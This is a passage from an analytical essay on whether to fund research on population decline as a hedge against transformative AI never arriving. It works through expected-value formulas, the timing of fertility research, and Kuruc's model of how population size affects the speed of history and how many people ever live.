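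Two corrections to the formula make little difference. First, transformative AI could arrive without ending the need for people, though the formula treats the two as one event. If AI arrives with a probability of 0.9 but people remain a bottleneck in a ninth of those cases, work on AI is worth 0.9W and the threshold falls to 0.31. Second, AI could cause human extinction, in which case work on depopulation would have no value. If extinction accounts for 0.1 of the 0.8, the hedge is worth 0.27V instead of 0.28V.

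The sizes of V and W matter far more. In the main example, the prospect of AI cuts the value of work on depopulation by less than a factor of four. If V and W are equal, depopulation is the better cause for anyone who puts the chance of AI below about 53%. If W is a hundred times V, it is the better cause only for someone who puts that chance below 1%. Two people can therefore disagree sharply about the chance of AI and still agree on which cause to fund.

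V depends above all on whether anyone can find a way to raise birth rates. Geruso acknowledges that there are no "shovel-ready solutions", and that governments may never have been able to make large, lasting changes in fertility. He takes this as a reason for research, since nobody yet knows what policy to recommend. But it also lowers V, because the research may find nothing that works.

### Society's budget and one donor's next dollar

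A hedge can be worth funding because the first few researchers in a field can take on the most useful questions, and later ones add less. If every dollar in a field did the same amount of good, all the money should go to the best field. Suppose instead that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, and let V and W now stand for the good done by one doubling. Society then does best by dividing its money in proportion to the two expected values, 0.28V and 0.8W.

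If V and W are equal, depopulation should get 26% of the combined budget. If V is a hundredth of W, depopulation should get $3.5 million for every $1 billion that goes to AI, which would still pay for a small research group.

A donor's best choice depends on how much others already give. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on AI work of this kind and V is a hundredth of W. The next dollar should then go to depopulation until that field gets $3.5 million a year, and to AI after that. The $10 million grant that Nater says started Spears's group would provide about that much a year if spent over three years. These amounts are illustrations, not estimates of actual spending. Society can be right to fund some work on depopulation even when a particular donor is right to fund something else.

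One commenter on *Debate* took almost exactly this position. The commenter thought depopulation deserved more attention and mainstream funding relative to the issues that dominate politics, but didn't want any money or talent to move to it from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty.

### Starting now or waiting until 2040

Geruso compares the study of depopulation today with climate science fifty years ago. Scientists were already measuring carbon dioxide in the air, but they lacked the computers to model the whole problem and the technology to replace fossil fuels. Their measurements were useful because the work that followed took so long.

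Fertility research is slow because the best measure of whether a policy works is how many children women have over their whole lives. If a government started a programme in 2030 for women aged 20, it would not have a reliable result until about 2055. A society that waits for clear signs of trouble before starting its first trials will therefore get its answers about a generation after those signs appear.

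But by waiting, people would also learn a great deal about AI. Alexander's median date for AI that can do most knowledge work is before 2040. If people learn by 2040 that AI has made population irrelevant, they can spend the money on something else.

Delay has a price, because a population on the path of the Spike that stabilises 14 years later will settle at a level about 9% lower. Take the work to be worth 9% less as a result, and let c be its cost, measured by the good the same money could do elsewhere. The two choices are then worth

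- start now: 0.28V − c
- wait: 0.2 × (0.91V − c), or about 0.18V − 0.2c

Starting now is better if c is below about 0.12V. A programme that costs 0.2V, for example, is worth 0.08V if it starts now and 0.14V if it waits. The calculation therefore supports doing cheap things soon, such as collecting data and running small trials, and holding back on very expensive ones, such as paying parents large sums solely to raise the future population.

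The loss from delay could exceed 9%. A commenter on the Forum argues that low birth rates reinforce themselves, because governments spend more on pensions and less on families as parents become a smaller share of voters, and because young people meet fewer babies. If this raised the loss from delay to 30%, the limit on c would rise to 0.175V. But the point of no return in Jones's model comes only after about 240 years of decline, so a 14-year delay would use up little of the available time. However, waiting until 2040 may not settle the matter, because people might know by then that AI can do most research, but not whether it will always need some human help.

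James Hughes, in his essay for IEET, draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. He thinks the future is so unpredictable that effects after 2100 should count for nothing. Under his weighting of the interests of people alive now, an action that benefits people by 2035 is worth six times as much as one that benefits them in 2080. By this reasoning, the hedge is worth almost nothing, since nearly all the losses in the Spike come after 2100.

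Hughes still favours child allowances, parental leave, free childcare and free higher education, because he expects them to improve life this century even if fertility stays below replacement. The case for these policies doesn't depend on an assumption about AI, so they are easier to justify than payments aimed only at the population of 2300. But Hughes concedes that his weighting depends mostly on his assumption about 2100, and a weight of exactly zero seems too low. Nobody knows what people in 2200 will want, but if their population is shrinking and they want to stop the decline, research on how to do so will be useful to them.

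### Verdicts on depopulation as a priority

The two researchers who argued in 2022 that most future people will be artificial also assessed population growth as a cause. Judging by effects on the far future, they considered three ways more people might help. They concluded that faster growth would be good, but that its benefits are "orders of magnitude smaller" than those of the top causes.

They expected little lasting effect on population size, partly because of artificial people and partly because they thought some high-fertility group would eventually reverse the decline. On economic growth, they pointed out that the share of Americans working in research could grow by 2% a year for 90 years, from 1% to 6%. They gave a 5 to 20% chance that world growth in income per person falls below 0.5% a year by 2100, compared with 35% in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They also agreed that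 a larger population would be more likely to leave survivors after a nuclear war, but thought that refuges and emergency food supplies would improve the odds of survival far more cheaply.

Their comparisons with cheaper alternatives are persuasive, but their confidence in a recovery is less so, given how quickly high-fertility groups have come to resemble their neighbours. They also left out the cost of raising birth rates and called their treatment of each argument relatively shallow. They allowed that population might compare better with other causes over the next 200 to 400 years, the period that most concerns Spears and Geruso. The verdict is a good reason not to treat depopulation as a top cause, but "orders of magnitude" is more precise than the evidence supports.

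The value of working on depopulation depends largely on whether a change in population lasts. If the total value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the number of people who will live, then raising the chance from 90% to 90.9% does as much good as making every future generation 1% larger. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden use standard population models to challenge the view that preventing extinction must come first. They find that other measures can also have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective. The chapter came out in 2025, in the same book as Geruso and Spears's.

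In the simplest such model, the average number of children per person doesn't depend on population size, so extra births today make every later generation larger by the same proportion. If the population instead grows to fill the available room, or a government steers it to a target, the extra births make no difference in the end. Alexandrie and Eden's result is therefore a strong objection to ruling out population on principle, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to produce a lasting rise in births at a reasonable price.

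Opinion on the Forum was divided in July 2025, when *Debate* asked readers to rate their agreement with the statement "Depopulation is Bad" on a scale. Of the eight commenters whose positions appear beside their comments, five disagreed, by 50% to 80%, and three agreed, by 60% to 90%. Commenters may not be typical of those who voted.

The scale also did not measure how much priority people gave to depopulation. One reader noted that strong disagreement could mean believing either that depopulation is good or that it hardly matters. One of the three who agreed thought depopulation was a smaller problem than factory farming or the risk of human extinction.

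### When more people only speed up history

So far, V has stood for the good that more people would do if AI didn't take over research. Kevin Kuruc, who wrote the Forum comment about 200 billion lives and a fatal technology, doubts that they would necessarily do any. He said he was developing the idea in that comment with Loren Fryxell, and his paper *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) sets out the underlying model.

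Kuruc starts from the same equation as Jones. If λ is 1, so that twice as many people find twice as many ideas, then

A^β = (today's A)^β + βα × person-years lived from now on

A person-year is one person living for one year. The date doesn't appear in the equation. With β = 3 and ideas now growing by 1% a year, people will have 1.59 times today's ideas after another 800 billion person-years. A population of 8 billion takes a century to live that many person-years, and a population of 4 billion takes two centuries. Both populations live the same number of person-years before reaching that level of ideas, and each person-year has the same knowledge available as its counterpart in the other population.

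For example, suppose that 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and that they will invent a valuable technology after a total of a trillion person-years. If 10 billion live in each of two centuries, the technology arrives at the end of the first century, so only the second 10 billion have it. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years and everyone has it for half their life. Either way, people live a trillion person-years without it and a trillion with it.

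This changes the meaning of the earlier comparisons between populations. Without AI, people in a shrinking population are 27% poorer after 300 years than people in a constant one *in the same year*. But fewer people have lived in the shrinking population by then. The gap disappears if one compares the trillionth person-year in each population instead. A larger population might still change how many people ever live, depending on what brings humanity to an end.

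| What ends humanity | Effect of a larger population on how many people ever live |
|---|---|
| An asteroid on a fixed date | More |
| A fatal technology, λ = 1 | No change |
| A fatal technology, λ below 1 | More |
| A fatal technology, λ above 1 | Fewer |
| A small risk from each person-year, such as a lone fanatic | No change |
| A danger that new technology reduces | More |
| Pressure on the environment from crowding | Depends on how fast the risk rises |
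| Birth rates that stay below replacement | More |

Suppose the fatal technology arrives when people have twice as many ideas as today. With λ = 1, a population of 8 billion reaches that point in 233 years and a population of 4 billion in 467 years. Both live 1.87 trillion person-years before then, so the extra people bring the end sooner without any benefit.

If duplicated work makes λ 0.75, the smaller population takes 392 years and lives only 1.57 trillion person-years, so the larger population has 19% more life in total. If researchers' gains from working together make λ 1.25, the larger population has 16% less, so those gains are a disadvantage to it when the research ends in disaster.

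The effect of a larger population also depends on how fast knowledge decays. When λ is 0.75, larger populations leave each person-year slightly worse off if knowledge decays by 0.1% a year, and better off if it decays by 0.3%. Kuruc thinks nobody has the evidence to tell these cases apart.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a related result about progress in general in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). If every kind of progress came a year earlier and humanity still ended on a fixed date, people would skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much better final level. If progress also brought the end forward by a year, they would skip today's year and gain nothing. This second case is worse than Kuruc's because it removes a year of life, whereas a larger population fits the same amount of life into fewer years.

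The benefit doesn't cancel out if dangerous technology already exists. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress then shortens the time people spend at each level of danger, and that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Suppose nuclear weapons carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until researchers find a reliable defence. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If half as many researchers take 200 years, it is 18%. The abstract of a later version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that total risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

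It is hard to say which case is closest to the truth. Kuruc cites a forecasting tournament in which experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and skilled general forecasters at 1%. Both groups attributed only 0.004 percentage points to natural causes, so the asteroid case deserves little weight. He thinks the most likely case may be one in which population makes no difference. But a larger population seems to help in more cases than it does harm, so he concludes that it would probably increase the number of people who ever live. On the Forum's scale, he put his agreement that depopulation is bad at 60%.

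His model weakens the hedge in the futures it is meant for, because the benefit of additional people may cancel out when people do the research. Additional people still mean additional lives if AI does the research. If the benefit has a 50% chance of cancelling out when people do the research, the expected value of work on depopulation falls from 0.28V to 0.18V, and work on AI is then the better choice whenever W is more than about 0.23V.
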